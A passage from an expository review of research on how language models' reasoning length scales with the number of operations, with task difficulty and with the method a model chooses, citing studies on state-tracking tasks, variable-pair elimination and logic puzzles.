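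Lee, Rush and Vafa described each task as a machine that moves from state to state. For the parity of 00110, the machine has two states, even and odd, and makes five moves. Across 11 models, the best chain length correlated strongly with the number of moves (0.80 on average) but weakly with the number of states (0.23). Models therefore seem to write roughly a fixed amount per operation. If they restated everything after each move, chains for the swap task would also get longer with more objects, so the weak correlation with states suggests that they often write less than that.

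Models also seem to use fewer steps where one pass is enough. When Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 tasks that are easy under BAPO, such as finding the largest number in a list or comparing two strings, it used few tokens and was highly accurate. On these two tasks it was nearly perfect even without reasoning, and its reasoning didn't get longer as the inputs grew. On the three hard problems, its reasoning grew with the number of items. A model that chose its step size well would behave this way, at least for inputs of up to about a hundred items.

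The size of a step can also depend on the method a model chooses. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models a table of trials with 3 to 16 on-off variables and asked which two variables determined the outcome. The models mostly tested pairs one at a time when there were few variables, but with more variables they tended to go through the trials and rule out many pairs at once. For example, if the rule is "both must be on", one positive trial rules out every pair with a variable that was off. The number of pairs rises from 6 with 4 variables to 120 with 16, but response length grew only linearly with the number of variables.

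The models wrote more when the rule required exactly one of the two variables to be on, or both to be in the same state. Ruling out pairs is less efficient for these rules, and the Qwen models hardly tried it. The reasoning models stayed almost perfect, while the versions without reasoning training got worse as variables were added. The extra text fits the idea that models take smaller steps where they are unreliable, but it could also come from testing more pairs with steps of the same size. Hu and colleagues counted characters per response, not per operation. They also did no reinforcement learning themselves, and the training they describe for these models did not explicitly penalize length.

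On problems beyond a model's ability, token use no longer indicates step size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles of increasing difficulty. From the easiest puzzles to the hardest, average length rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), failed attempts got shorter as problems got harder. The average length of Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 79,100 to 54,800. The models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, so they abandoned each approach sooner instead of working through it in smaller steps.
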